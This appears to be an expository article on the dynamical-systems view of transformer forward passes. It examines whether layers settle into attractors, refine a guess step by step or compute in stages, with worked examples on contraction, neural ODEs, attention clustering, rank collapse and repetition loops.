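# Do transformer layers settle into attractors or refine step by step? The dynamical-systems view of language model computation

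## What is a forward pass, and what would it mean for it to settle?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It passes each token through a stack of layers that share a design but have different learned weights. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from the input tokens to a probability for every possible next token.

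Researchers disagree about what the stack does during that run. Some treat it as a dynamical system, one whose state changes step by step under a rule, and think the layers draw the state towards stable states. Others think the layers repeatedly refine a single guess, or that they carry out a sequence of different operations, with later ones building on earlier results. The answer matters for interpretability, the study of what a network's internal states represent, because a state from the last few layers would mean something different if the system had settled than if it were still partway through a calculation.

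### One token's path through the layers

Take the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and follow its last token, "of". The model will predict the next word from the final state of that token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta and a common test subject, the first step is a table lookup that turns the token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, its embedding $h_0$. Each of the model's 32 layers then adds to that vector twice. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ computes

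$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l,$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l.$$

Attention moves information between tokens by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from the current token and the ones before it, so the state at "of" can come to contain information about the Eiffel Tower. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network) then processes each token separately. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. This design, called Pre-LN, is now the usual one. It normalises only the copy of the running vector that goes into attention or the MLP, so the running vector itself can grow.

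After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: $y = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)W^{out})$, where $L$ is the number of layers. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

Writing $f_l(h_l)$ for $a_l + m_l$ shortens the whole layer to

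$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).$$

The term $f_l(h_l)$ is the layer's update. (The shorthand hides the other tokens, whose states attention also uses.) Adding up the updates, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does, gives the final state as the embedding plus everything the layers contributed:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(h_l).$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the term to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) and links it to how each layer adds to its input, whereas a layer in an older kind of network would replace it.

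Each of the 32 updates in the sum can depend on the ones before it. The update at layer 20, for example, is a function of $h_{20}$, which already contains all the earlier updates, so changing an early update may change every later one. How much the later updates change is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about depth is over the answer. Each layer runs only once per forward pass, so layer 5 can affect layer 20 within that pass, but layer 20 can't affect layer 5.

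### Why depth looks like time

"New state equals old state plus a change" is also how a computer simulates a moving object. Suppose a differential equation $dx/dt = f(x,t)$ gives the velocity at every position and time. Euler's method follows the motion in small jumps of length $s$:

$$x(t+s) \approx x(t) + s\,f(x(t),t).$$

When $s = 1$ and $t$ is the layer number, this is the residual equation. The successive states $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_L$ form a trajectory through a 4,096-dimensional space. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the tokens as particles, their states as positions, and attention as the force between them. Several groups had proposed viewing residual networks in general as dynamical systems by 2017, before the idea was applied to language models.

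The dynamical-systems view provides useful tools such as the Jacobian, the matrix $J_l = \partial h_{l+1}/\partial h_l$, which *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses as a local description of each layer. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the state just before layer $l$ changes the layer's output by roughly $J_l\delta$. An experimenter can therefore use the Jacobian to see whether a layer shrinks, stretches or rotates a small disturbance.

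The analogy has weak points, some of which Farid lists. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, which makes the system non-autonomous. The run is also short, between 6 and about 100 steps, whereas much of the classical theory describes long-run behavior. Whether a trained residual network approaches a differential equation as its depth grows depends on how training starts and how the design scales the updates. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) use methods from neuroscience to study the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as an evolving system, but they acknowledge that transformers lack the inherent dynamics of recurrent networks, which repeatedly feed their state back through the same weights.

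Any stack of layers with additive updates fits the equation, including one whose state never settles.

### Fixed points, attractors, basins and contractions

A map is a rule that takes a state and returns the next one. For example, the state could be a single number and the rule $x \to 0.5x + 1$. Applying the rule repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Starting from 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. Both trajectories approach 2.

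The number 2 is a fixed point of the map $x \to 0.5x + 1$, meaning that the map returns it unchanged, since $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$. In residual form, the map is $x \to x + (1 - 0.5x)$, and the update $1 - 0.5x$ is zero only at $x = 2$.

This map is also a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed factor. Here it halves the distance: $|F(x) - F(y)| = 0.5\,|x - y|$. Banach proved that a contraction on a space without gaps, such as the number line, has exactly one fixed point and that every trajectory converges to it. The trajectory from 10 converges quickly, starting 8 away from the fixed point and coming within 0.01 of it after ten steps.

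Fixed points don't always attract. The map $x \to 2x - 2$ also leaves 2 unchanged, but a trajectory starting at 2.1 moves away to 2.2, 2.4 and 2.8. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby trajectories approach and then stay near. Its basin is the set of starting points whose trajectories do this. For $x \to 0.5x + 1$, the basin of 2 is the whole number line.

If all of a language model's layers applied the same contraction for long enough, every prompt would lead to the same answer. Anyone who proposes attractors in a forward pass must therefore propose many, each with its own basin. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a chapter of lecture notes on iterated maps, gives a simple example with two attractors, 0 and 1. Repeatedly applying $x \to x^2(3 - 2x)$ moves starting points between 0 and ½ toward 0 and those between ½ and 1 toward 1.

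The same notes define an attracting set strictly, with three conditions. The map must send the set onto itself, trajectories that start close to it must stay close, and all trajectories from some surrounding region must converge to it. Convergence alone isn't enough. The notes describe a map on a circle under which every trajectory ends at one point, but a trajectory that starts just past that point first travels far away from it. They also explain that the word "attractor" only describes where typical trajectories go, and doesn't imply some agency that pulls them there, as evolutionary biologists whom the author met had thought.

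All of these definitions involve applying the same map repeatedly, but a transformer applies each of its layers only once. This is a serious objection to describing a forward pass in terms of attractors.

### Layers, training steps and generated tokens

Three separate literatures on language models use the word "dynamics", each for a different process, and results from one don't automatically apply to the others. Farid calls these processes clocks. The layer clock is the one described above, with the weights and the input text held fixed. The training clock ticks once per optimisation step. In the simplest version, the weights $\theta$ change by $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The generation clock ticks once per output token. At each tick,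 the model draws a token from its predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole stack again.

Generation is the easiest to confuse with depth because something very like an attractor does occur there. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sometimes repeats the same phrase endlessly, and Farid found that during such loops the hidden state converges onto a periodic orbit, following nearly the same path with each repetition. In this case the model does run the same weights repeatedly on its own output. But this doesn't show that the state settles between the first and twelfth layers of a single GPT-2 forward pass.

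*Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes horizontal from vertical trajectories. A horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's state at one layer as generation proceeds. A vertical trajectory follows one token's state up through the layers. The question of whether layers settle is about vertical trajectories.

### Three descriptions and what each predicts

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) hypothesize that a model's layers act as contractions towards a separate attractor for each concept. They found that in Llama 3.1 8B, questions about *The Lord of the Rings* that share almost no words have nearly the same representation at layer 24. Their working model replaces all the layers up to that point with repeated applications of one map, $V \to MV + t$, where $M$ is a matrix that shrinks distances. This map has the same form as the one-number example,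 but in 4,096 dimensions.

If the attractor description is right, later layers should bring the state back after a small push off its path, provided it stays inside the basin. Once the state has reached the attractor, extra steps should not change it. The clustering of related prompts is weaker evidence than either of these results would be, because layers that only identified a text's topic would also place texts on the same topic close together.

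Iterated refinement comes from work on image recognition. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, wanted to explain why deleting almost any layer from certain very deep networks did so little harm. They proposed that a group of successive layers all estimate the same features. The first layer of the group supplies a rough estimate and the others improve it. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after layer $k$ and $A_i$ is the value it is heading for, then the claim is

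$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

for every layer in the group. The estimate is right on average from the start, and what falls from layer to layer is the spread of its errors.

For language models, the estimate is usually the prediction of the next token. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) describes the hypothesis as each layer moving the state in a direction that lowers the loss. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called "Guess-then-Refine", in which early layers tend to predict common words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. In any version, neighbouring layers should do similar work, so removing one should reduce performance only slightly, and predictions decoded from intermediate layers should improve steadily with depth.

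But *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that similar small updates can arise. The layers might trace a smooth path, as an Euler simulation does, in which case consecutive updates should point in related directions. Or each layer might make the same contribution on average but with its own error, so that the errors partly cancel in the sum and consecutive updates would correlate only weakly. In both cases, deeper models should take smaller steps.

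Refinement can happen without an attractor, though the literature doesn't always make this clear. Suppose each of 20 layers adds 0.1 to an estimate that starts at 0, so that it reaches its target of 2. Adding an error of 1 halfway through makes the estimate finish at 3, because the updates don't depend on the current state. Under $x \to 0.5x + 1$, the same error would shrink to about 0.001 in ten steps. Perturbing a state is therefore a more informative test than deleting a layer, since a harmless deletion would be equally consistent with refinement and with layers that all share one attractor.

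On the staged view, the order of the layers matters because later layers depend on earlier results. *The Transformer Cookbook* compares a transformer to a straight-line program, in which each layer sets some components of the vector and later layers can use whatever earlier ones have set. Consider the prompt "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is". A model that works this out in steps has to find France before Paris, and since information can't flow back down the stack, the layers that find the capital must come after those that find the country. Csordás and colleagues reason that, on this view, questions with more steps should use more layers, and the later steps should happen later in the stack. Liu and colleagues add that the states for simple inputs should stop changing early, while those for harder inputs continue to change. Removing or reordering layers should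 seriously harm the model's performance, because a layer would then receive input it can't use.

There is also a looser kind of staging, a broad division of labour by depth. Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. joining word fragments into whole words and names
2. building up features of the text
3. turning those features into candidate predictions
4. sharpening the final distribution

More than one of these descriptions can be true of the same model. Greff and colleagues described both refinement and staging, with layers refining features within a group and the kind of feature changing between groups. In the four-stage scheme, feature building is itself iterative. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, describes specialised circuits and iterative inference as "non-competing" ideas. Liu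 and colleagues likewise allow that one way of using depth may dominate while others coexist with it. Even a single layer has many attention heads and thousands of neurons, so it could refine one thing while computing another for the first time. This is partly why there are several competing measures of effective depth, the number of layers that do distinct or useful sequential work.

Lad and colleagues caution that their stages have fuzzy boundaries and describe aggregate patterns. They say that particular kinds of token probably follow more individual paths, for example when the model recalls a fact. A description that fits the average token well could therefore still be wrong about the token where the model has to produce "Paris".

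## Can a stack of different layers have an attractor?

The objection that each layer runs only once is part of a larger case against attractors in a forward pass, which rests on the architecture alone:

1. Every layer has its own weights, so the pass never applies one map repeatedly.
2. The pass ends after some tens of layers, so the state has no long run in which to converge.
3. No layer reads the output of a later layer at the same token, so the wiring contains no feedback loop.
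4. A fixed point belongs to a single map, and the definition of an attractor concerns repeated application over a long run. A forward pass therefore has neither.

The premises are true of standard transformers, though not of looped transformers, which reuse a block of layers. The conclusion follows if "attractor" keeps its textbook meaning. But people who talk about attractors in language models mostly care about the more practical question of whether a disturbed state moves back towards the path it would otherwise have taken, which the architecture doesn't determine.

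### Unrolling a loop

The missing feedback loop matters less than it seems, because any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps has a feed-forward twin. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, start from the recurrent rule

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + K(h_{t-1}),$$

where $K$ is a nonlinear function. A diagram of this network shows one block with its output wired back to its input. Copying the block ten times and stacking the copies gives a ten-block residual network in which no block reads the output of a later one. Both networks compute exactly the same ten states. If the recurrent one approaches a fixed point, so does the stack.

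The two networks match only because the copies share their weights. Liao and Poggio call such a system time-invariant and an ordinary residual network time-variant. They trained both kinds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, and found that sharing the weights preserved most of the accuracy. From this they conjectured that very deep networks work well because they approximate recurrent computation. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that a network can classify these images nearly as well when its blocks share weights. Blocks with separate weights may still learn to do different things. Even the shared-weight networks did not repeat exactly the same map, because Liao and Poggio computed a separate mean and standard deviation for normalization at each step. Performance generally suffered when the steps shared these statistics.

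So the weight of the argument falls on the differences between layers.

### Three maps, each used once

Suppose a stack has three layers, and the state is again a single number. The layers apply $0.5x + 1$, then $0.5x - 3$, then $0.5x + 4$.

| | Start | After $0.5x+1$ | After $0.5x-3$ | After $0.5x+4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trajectory | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 2.75 |
| Second trajectory | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
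| Gap | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The three maps have fixed points at 2, −6 and 8, and neither trajectory settles at any of them. The stack still corrects most of a disturbance, because the gap between the trajectories shrinks to an eighth of its original size. An error of 10 at the bottom becomes 1.25 at the top.

The stack as a whole does have a fixed point, at 22/7 (about 3.14), because its layers combine into the single map $x \to 0.125x + 2.75$. But a state that starts there moves to 2.57, then to −1.71, then back to 3.14. It would repeat this cycle only if something fed the output back into the first layer, which doesn't happen within a forward pass.

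Control theory has separate names for settling and for correcting. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, contrasts stability around an equilibrium with incremental stability, in which any two trajectories $\xi_0$ and $\xi_1$ approach each other exponentially:

$$\|\xi_1(t) - \xi_0(t)\| \le Ce^{-\alpha t}\,\|\xi_1(0) - \xi_0(0)\|.$$

The three maps satisfy this with $C = 1$ and $\alpha = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per layer. The definition doesn't involve a resting state.

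A contracting system with a changing rule can still have a moving target. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) bounds how far the state eventually lags behind the current rule's equilibrium. The bound is proportional to how fast the rule's parameters change, and it tightens as the contraction gets stronger. For example, if a long series of halving maps had fixed points at 2, 2.1, 2.2 and so on, the state would end up trailing the current fixed point by 0.1. In the table, where the fixed point jumps from 2 to −6 to 8, the first trajectory finishes 5.25 away from the last fixed point. So it makes sense to say a language model's state follows a moving attractor only if neighboring layers pull towards nearby states, which there is no particular reason to expect if the layers do quite different jobs.

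If each of 32 different layers halved the distance between any two states, states that started 10 apart would end about 0.000000002 apart. The model would then give practically the same answer to every prompt, as it would if a single contracting layer were repeated. Since real models answer different prompts differently, any contraction has to be confined to certain regions of the state space or certain directions in it.

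### Attraction between a first and a last step

A well-known trick turns a non-autonomous system into a single map by making the layer number part of the state: $(x, l) \to (F_l(x),\, l+1)$. Newman, Lucas and Stefanovska (2018), in *Limitations of the asymptotic approach to dynamics*, call it a severe misconception that this brings such systems under the standard theory. The layer number increases forever, so the enlarged system has no fixed points or periodic orbits.

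For systems whose rules change over time, mathematicians have changed the definition of attraction. *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) describes one version, the pullback attractor, as a set that can change with time. If the system starts further and further in the past, its state at a fixed present moment gets arbitrarily close to the set at that moment. In a transformer, this would mean adding more and more layers before the current one, but a trained model has a first layer, so its computation can't start any earlier. *Attractivity and Bifurcation for Nonautonomous Dynamical Systems* (Rasmussen, 2006) defines attraction separately for the past, the future, all time and a finite interval, and only the finite-interval definition fits a forward pass, because a model has a finite number of layers.

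Finite-time attraction can be quite dramatic. Newman and colleagues studied a pair of oscillators, one driving the other, with a phase difference $\theta$ that obeys

$$\dot\theta = -a\sin\theta + k + A\,g(t).$$

Here $g(t)$ is a slow random drift in the driver's frequency, and $A$ sets the size of the drift. They constructed $g$ on a finite interval with no natural continuation, so the system has no long-term behavior. They then simulated 50 evenly spaced starting phases. When $A$ was below a threshold, the final phases were spread around the circle. Above the threshold, nearly all the trajectories ended in a tight cluster, because for part of the run the equation had a momentary stable equilibrium and the trajectories had time to reach and follow it.

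A system that runs for a finite time can thus still attract, provided its rule changes slowly compared with the speed of attraction. The simulated run lasted about 628,000 seconds, with $k$ set to one radian per second. A forward pass through Llama 3.1 8B has 32 steps, and the rule changes at each one.

Attractors are also less well defined in finite time. Giesl and Rasmussen's *Areas of attraction for nonautonomous differential equations on finite time intervals* studies whole areas of attraction because attracting trajectories aren't unique over a finite interval. In the table's example, every trajectory draws its neighbors closer, whether it starts at 0, 10 or anywhere else, and there is no long-time limit to single one out.

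The choice of distance also matters more. Suppose a layer takes the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) to (100, 2) and (100, −2). The distance between them doubles from 2 to 4, while the angle falls from about 11 degrees to about 2. A transformer normalizes its state before applying the output matrix, so the angle may well be the better measure. A claim that some layers attract is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies which layers, which region and which distance.

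The Lyapunov exponent needs the same kind of adjustment. In chaos theory it is the long-run average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, use a version for a fixed number of layers $L$:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{L}\log \sigma_{\max}(J_{L-1}\cdots J_1 J_0).$$

The $J$s are the layers' Jacobians, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which their product stretches any small disturbance. A negative $\lambda$ means every small disturbance shrinks overall. For the three maps, the product is 0.125, so $\lambda = \frac{1}{3}\ln 0.125 \approx -0.69$. Since only the product matters, a stack can contract overall even if one of its layers expands.

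Storm and colleagues calculated this exponent for small classifiers without residual connections. One network classified points in a plane as inside or outside a circle. Large positive exponents formed a ridge along the boundary, which the researchers interpreted as separating two basins of attraction. Another network, with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons, classified handwritten digits. Its exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. When the researchers gradually altered an image of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary and fell again on the other side.

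These regions can reasonably be called basins, but they are weak evidence that layers restore disturbed states. An accurate classifier has to treat similar digits alike and separate inputs on either side of a boundary, so a similar pattern might arise however its layers classified them. The ridges also faded as Storm and colleagues widened the layers, and the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 numbers wide.

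### Layers as steps along a smooth path

Some researchers get around the differences between layers by treating the layers as samples from one smoothly changing process. Farid traces this idea to several papers, including one by Weinan E in 2017. In 2018 Chen, Rubanova and colleagues presented neural ordinary differential equations, which replace the stack of layers with an equation and a numerical solver. In 2019 Lu and colleagues extended the idea to transformers, treating each layer as one step in a numerical simulation of interacting particles.

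If a network really did follow such an equation, neighboring layers would do nearly the same thing. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, worked out when this happens. They consider a residual network with $N$ layers and updates scaled down by $N$,

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac{1}{N}f(x_n, \theta_n),$$

where $\theta_n$ stands for the weights of layer $n$. They compare it with a differential equation whose velocity matches $f(\cdot,\theta_n)$ at time $n/N$ and changes smoothly in between. The gap between the two is at most

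$$\frac{e^K - 1}{2K}\cdot\frac{C_N}{N},$$

where $K$ limits how sharply the velocity varies with the state, and $C_N$ limits the acceleration along the path. The division by $N$ might suggest that any deep enough network will do. But acceleration includes the change from one layer's weights to the next, and if neighboring layers differ by a fixed amount, $C_N$ grows as fast as $N$.

One of their counterexamples uses $f(x,\theta) = \theta^2$, with weights that alternate between 1 and −1. Every layer adds $1/N$, so the network moves the state by exactly 1. In the matching equation, the weight changes continuously from 1 to −1 and back, passing through 0, where the velocity is zero. The equation therefore moves the state by only 1/3. The gap of 2/3 remains no matter how many layers the network has.

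Sander and colleagues also proved that if a network with linear layers has a small initial loss and the weights of neighboring layers start out within about $1/N$ of each other, training keeps them that close, and the network converges to a differential equation as its depth increases. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) shows that for nonlinear layers, the gap at the last layer is at most a constant times the sum of $1/L$ and the greatest distance between the layers' weights and a smooth curve. Both results depend on the weights changing gradually with depth, which a residual stream doesn't guarantee.

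Limited depth is another obstacle. If layers take small steps, one can approximately recover earlier states by running the network backwards, which saves memory during training. Sander and colleagues tried this on ResNet-101, an image classifier, using the method only in a stage with 23 blocks, and training on the large ImageNet dataset failed. Their analysis shows that the recovery error falls only in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of blocks. The method did work in much deeper networks. Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, is closer in depth to the failed case, and its updates aren't scaled by $1/N$.

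Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, argues for contraction in transformers specifically. The central theorem uses a single function $f$ for all layers, so it leaves out the very feature on which the feed-forward argument rests. Contraction then follows if

$$\langle f(x)-f(y),\, x-y\rangle \le \lambda\|x-y\|^2 \quad \text{with } \lambda < 0,$$

which means that the updates push any two states towards each other. Fein-Ashley assumes this condition and illustrates the theory on a ten-dimensional linear system built to be stable. Whether trained transformers satisfy it is a separate, empirical question.

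Even a contracting equation can produce expanding layers if the steps are too long. The equation $dx/dt = -3x$ pulls every state towards 0. An Euler step of length 1 turns it into $x \to x - 3x = -2x$, which takes 1 to −2, then 4, then −8. Farid explains that, for an equation of this form, the layers contract only if the step length times the decay rate is below 2.

The differential-equation reading also doesn't imply settling for a more basic reason, which is that it covers a fixed length of time. With updates scaled by $1/N$, adding layers divides the same unit of time into finer steps, so even an infinitely deep network covers only that one unit. For example, the equation $dx/dt = 1 - 0.5x$ has an attracting fixed point at 2, but a state starting from 0 reaches only about 0.79 at time 1. Adding layers approximates that value more accurately but doesn't bring the state closer to 2.

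### Feedback between tokens

The claim that no layer reads a later layer's output holds for one token in one pass. Attention also lets a token use results computed at earlier tokens. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", suppose layer 15 computes at "Tower" that the text is about France. Attention at "of" can use that result from layer 16 onwards, but not in layer 5, because each layer reads earlier tokens' states as they were on entering that layer. During generation, the model keeps the vectors that attention computed for earlier tokens, so the result stays available to later tokens, still only from layer 16 onwards.

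The last layer's output reaches the first layer only through the sampled token, which carries much less information than that output. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each sampled token carries at most 17 bits, while the state used to produce it contains 4,096 numbers.

The feed-forward argument doesn't apply to generation, because generation reuses the same weights for every token. Generation can have real attractors, but it can also be unstable. *Chaos in reason* reports that tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings can make the later hidden states diverge in sudden jumps.

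The clearest attractor is the repetition loop. Strictly, the state during generation is the whole text so far, which grows and never returns to an earlier value, so Farid applies the term only to the most recent tokens. He compares a loop to a well from which random noise occasionally knocks a particle. The depth of the well is the logit gap $\Delta$, the lead of the loop's next token over its best competitor. The noise is the sampling temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax. With a single competitor, the chance of leaving the loop at a given step is

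$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/T}} \approx e^{-\Delta/T} \quad \text{when } T \text{ is small}.$$

A gap of 2 gives a chance of about 1.8% at $T = 0.5$ and 12% at $T = 1$. Over a full cycle at low temperature, the smallest gap in the loop matters most.

Farid tested this on GPT-2 and on Pythia-160M, a small open research model. When the models always chose the most likely token, 37 of 40 prompts ended in a loop in each model. The well deepened as a loop repeated. In GPT-2 the median smallest gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. In most loops the gap then levelled off, so sampling at any temperature above zero would eventually escape the loop, though the text often ends first. At $T = 0.31$ the typical GPT-2 loop had an 89% chance of lasting to the end of a 320-token run, compared with 6% at $T = 0.75$. Larger models had deeper wells. Across the Pythia models,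 the median final gap rose from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at one billion.

Farid also tried to break the loops by raising the temperature whenever one appeared. With a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of GPT-2 texts ending in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. He attributes the remaining repetition to the repeated phrases already in the context, which the model still processes on every pass, however randomly it samples.

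## Does attention by itself pull tokens together?

The best theoretical case for attractors in a forward pass comes from attention, which the one-number examples above left out. Attention computes weighted averages, and repeated averaging makes values more alike. Suppose two tokens have the states 0 and 10, and at each step a token's new state is 70% of its own value plus 30% of the other's. The states move to 3 and 7, then to 4.2 and 5.8. Each step shrinks the gap to 40% of its previous size, so both states approach 5.

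A transformer layer does more than average, so whether tokens still come together depends on which of its other parts a theorem includes.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, model a whole prompt as a set of interacting particles. Each token is a point on a sphere, because normalisation fixes the length of its vector. Time stands for depth, as in the differential-equation reading, and attention is the force between the particles. In the simplest version, a token with state $x_i$ moves with velocity

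$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\!\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}\, x_j\right), \qquad Z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_k\rangle}.$$

Here $\langle x_i, x_j\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens. The exponential gives more weight to tokens that point in similar directions, and $\beta$ sets how strong this effect is. Dividing by $Z_i$ makes the weights sum to 1. The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the pull perpendicular to the sphere's surface, so the token stays on the sphere.

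In a real attention head, query and key matrices determine the attention weights, and a value matrix determines what the head averages. The simplified equation sets all three matrices to the identity at every depth. It has a single head and no MLP, but it keeps the residual connection. Every token attends to every other, including later ones.

Under these assumptions, in three or more dimensions and for any $\beta \ge 0$, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point. (Geshkovski and colleagues credit this general version to other mathematicians.) The argument uses an energy,

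$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_j\rangle},$$

which is larger when tokens are closer together. The motion never lowers it, and its only peaks are arrangements in which all the tokens coincide. The tokens can also balance in other arrangements, but almost any nudge sends them uphill again.

Geshkovski and colleagues prove that tokens starting at random positions on the sphere converge exponentially fast if the sphere has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. This holds for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. The tokens converge because, with that many dimensions, they all start in one hemisphere, and attention draws the outermost ones inward. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so it would meet the dimension condition for prompts of up to 4,096 tokens.

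The value matrix matters much more. Setting it to minus the identity reverses the force, so tokens repel each other and the energy falls. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the weights don't change with depth, the shape the tokens approach depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix. So attention doesn't always pull tokens together, because the attention weights determine which tokens are combined, but the value matrix determines which way the combination pushes.

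### Clusters that last before they merge

A collapse after infinitely many layers may have little bearing on a model with 32. For two tokens that start at right angles, the model gives a simple equation for the cosine $c$ between them:

$$\dot{c} = \frac{2(1-c^2)}{1+e^{\beta(1-c)}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the cosine starts at 0, initially rises at 0.54 per unit of time, and passes 0.99 within four units. With $\beta = 9$, it initially rises at only 0.00025 per unit and is still about 0.008 after 32 units. The theory doesn't determine how much time one layer represents, but if each layer counts as one unit, the pair with $\beta = 1$ would merge in Llama's early layers, while the pair with $\beta = 9$ would reach the last layer almost unmoved.

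With more tokens, something in between can happen. Tokens that start near one another merge quickly into a few clusters, and the clusters then stay apart for a long time. This is metastability, a state that looks permanent for a long while but eventually ends. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that it occurs when the tokens start in well-separated groups. If $\alpha$ is the largest cosine between tokens in different groups (with some margin), the groups remain separate for at least

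$$T \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\, e^{(1-\alpha)\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how wide each group is. In their simulation of five tokens on a circle with $\beta = 4$, two clusters had formed by time 9 and lasted until about time 356. The energy rises like a staircase, with long flat stretches while the clusters wait and sudden jumps when two of them merge.

This clustered state is a better candidate for an attractor in a real model than the final collapse, because different prompts could lead to different sets of clusters. But the theorem assumes that the groups already exist at the start, so it does more to explain why clusters last than why they form. Simulations suggest the assumption is stricter than necessary. In *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024), tokens spread almost evenly around a circle settle into equally spaced clusters, though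 the paper's analysis assumes this last stage without proving it.

These results assume that the weights are the same at every layer. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) considers attention that changes over time, and compares a token to a ball on a hill whose summit moves. Whether the ball stays near the summit depends on how fast the summit moves, as with the moving fixed points in the previous section.

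### Rank collapse

A separate line of work reached a similar conclusion by studying transformers with some components removed. If the token states form the rows of a matrix and all the rows are identical, the matrix has rank one and the model can no longer tell its tokens apart. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that attention layers without residual connections (also called skip connections) or MLPs can approach this state extremely quickly.

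Let $r_l$ be the distance between the matrix at layer $l$ and the nearest matrix with identical rows. Their bound has the form

$$r_{l+1} \le C\, r_l^3,$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads. With $C = 1$, a distance of 0.5 would fall to 0.125, then to 0.002, then to 0.000000007. The cube arises because similar tokens receive similar attention scores, so as the tokens converge, each one averages over the others more evenly. The bound guarantees collapse only if the tokens start close enough together for the size of the weights, although in experiments the collapse was more widespread.

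Skip connections oppose this because they carry the old differences forward. In the opening example, averaging moved 0 and 10 to 3 and 7. Adding those averages to the old states gives 3 and 17, so the gap grows from 10 to 14. But it still shrinks relative to the mean, from 2 times the mean to 1.4 times. This explains how the particle model can include residual updates and still collapse once normalisation removes the overall growth. Dong and colleagues proved only that, with skip connections, infinitely many settings of the weights avoid collapse, for example those that make attention contribute nothing.

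MLPs can oppose collapse by stretching small differences between tokens. The more an MLP stretches these differences, the higher the upper bound on $r_{l+1}$, which allows slower collapse but doesn't guarantee it.

The experiments suggest that skip connections do much to prevent collapse. Dong and colleagues ran excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through three trained models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. When they removed the skip connections, the token representations rapidly collapsed together in all three models, with or without the MLPs. The researchers warn that this is an unfair test of the MLPs, which were not trained on such inputs. They also trained a one-layer transformer to trace two arcs of a circle and then ran it repeatedly on its own output. Without skip connections or MLPs, the two paths tended to merge. Adding either one stopped the collapse or slowed it drastically.

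### Normalisation and MLPs can change the outcome

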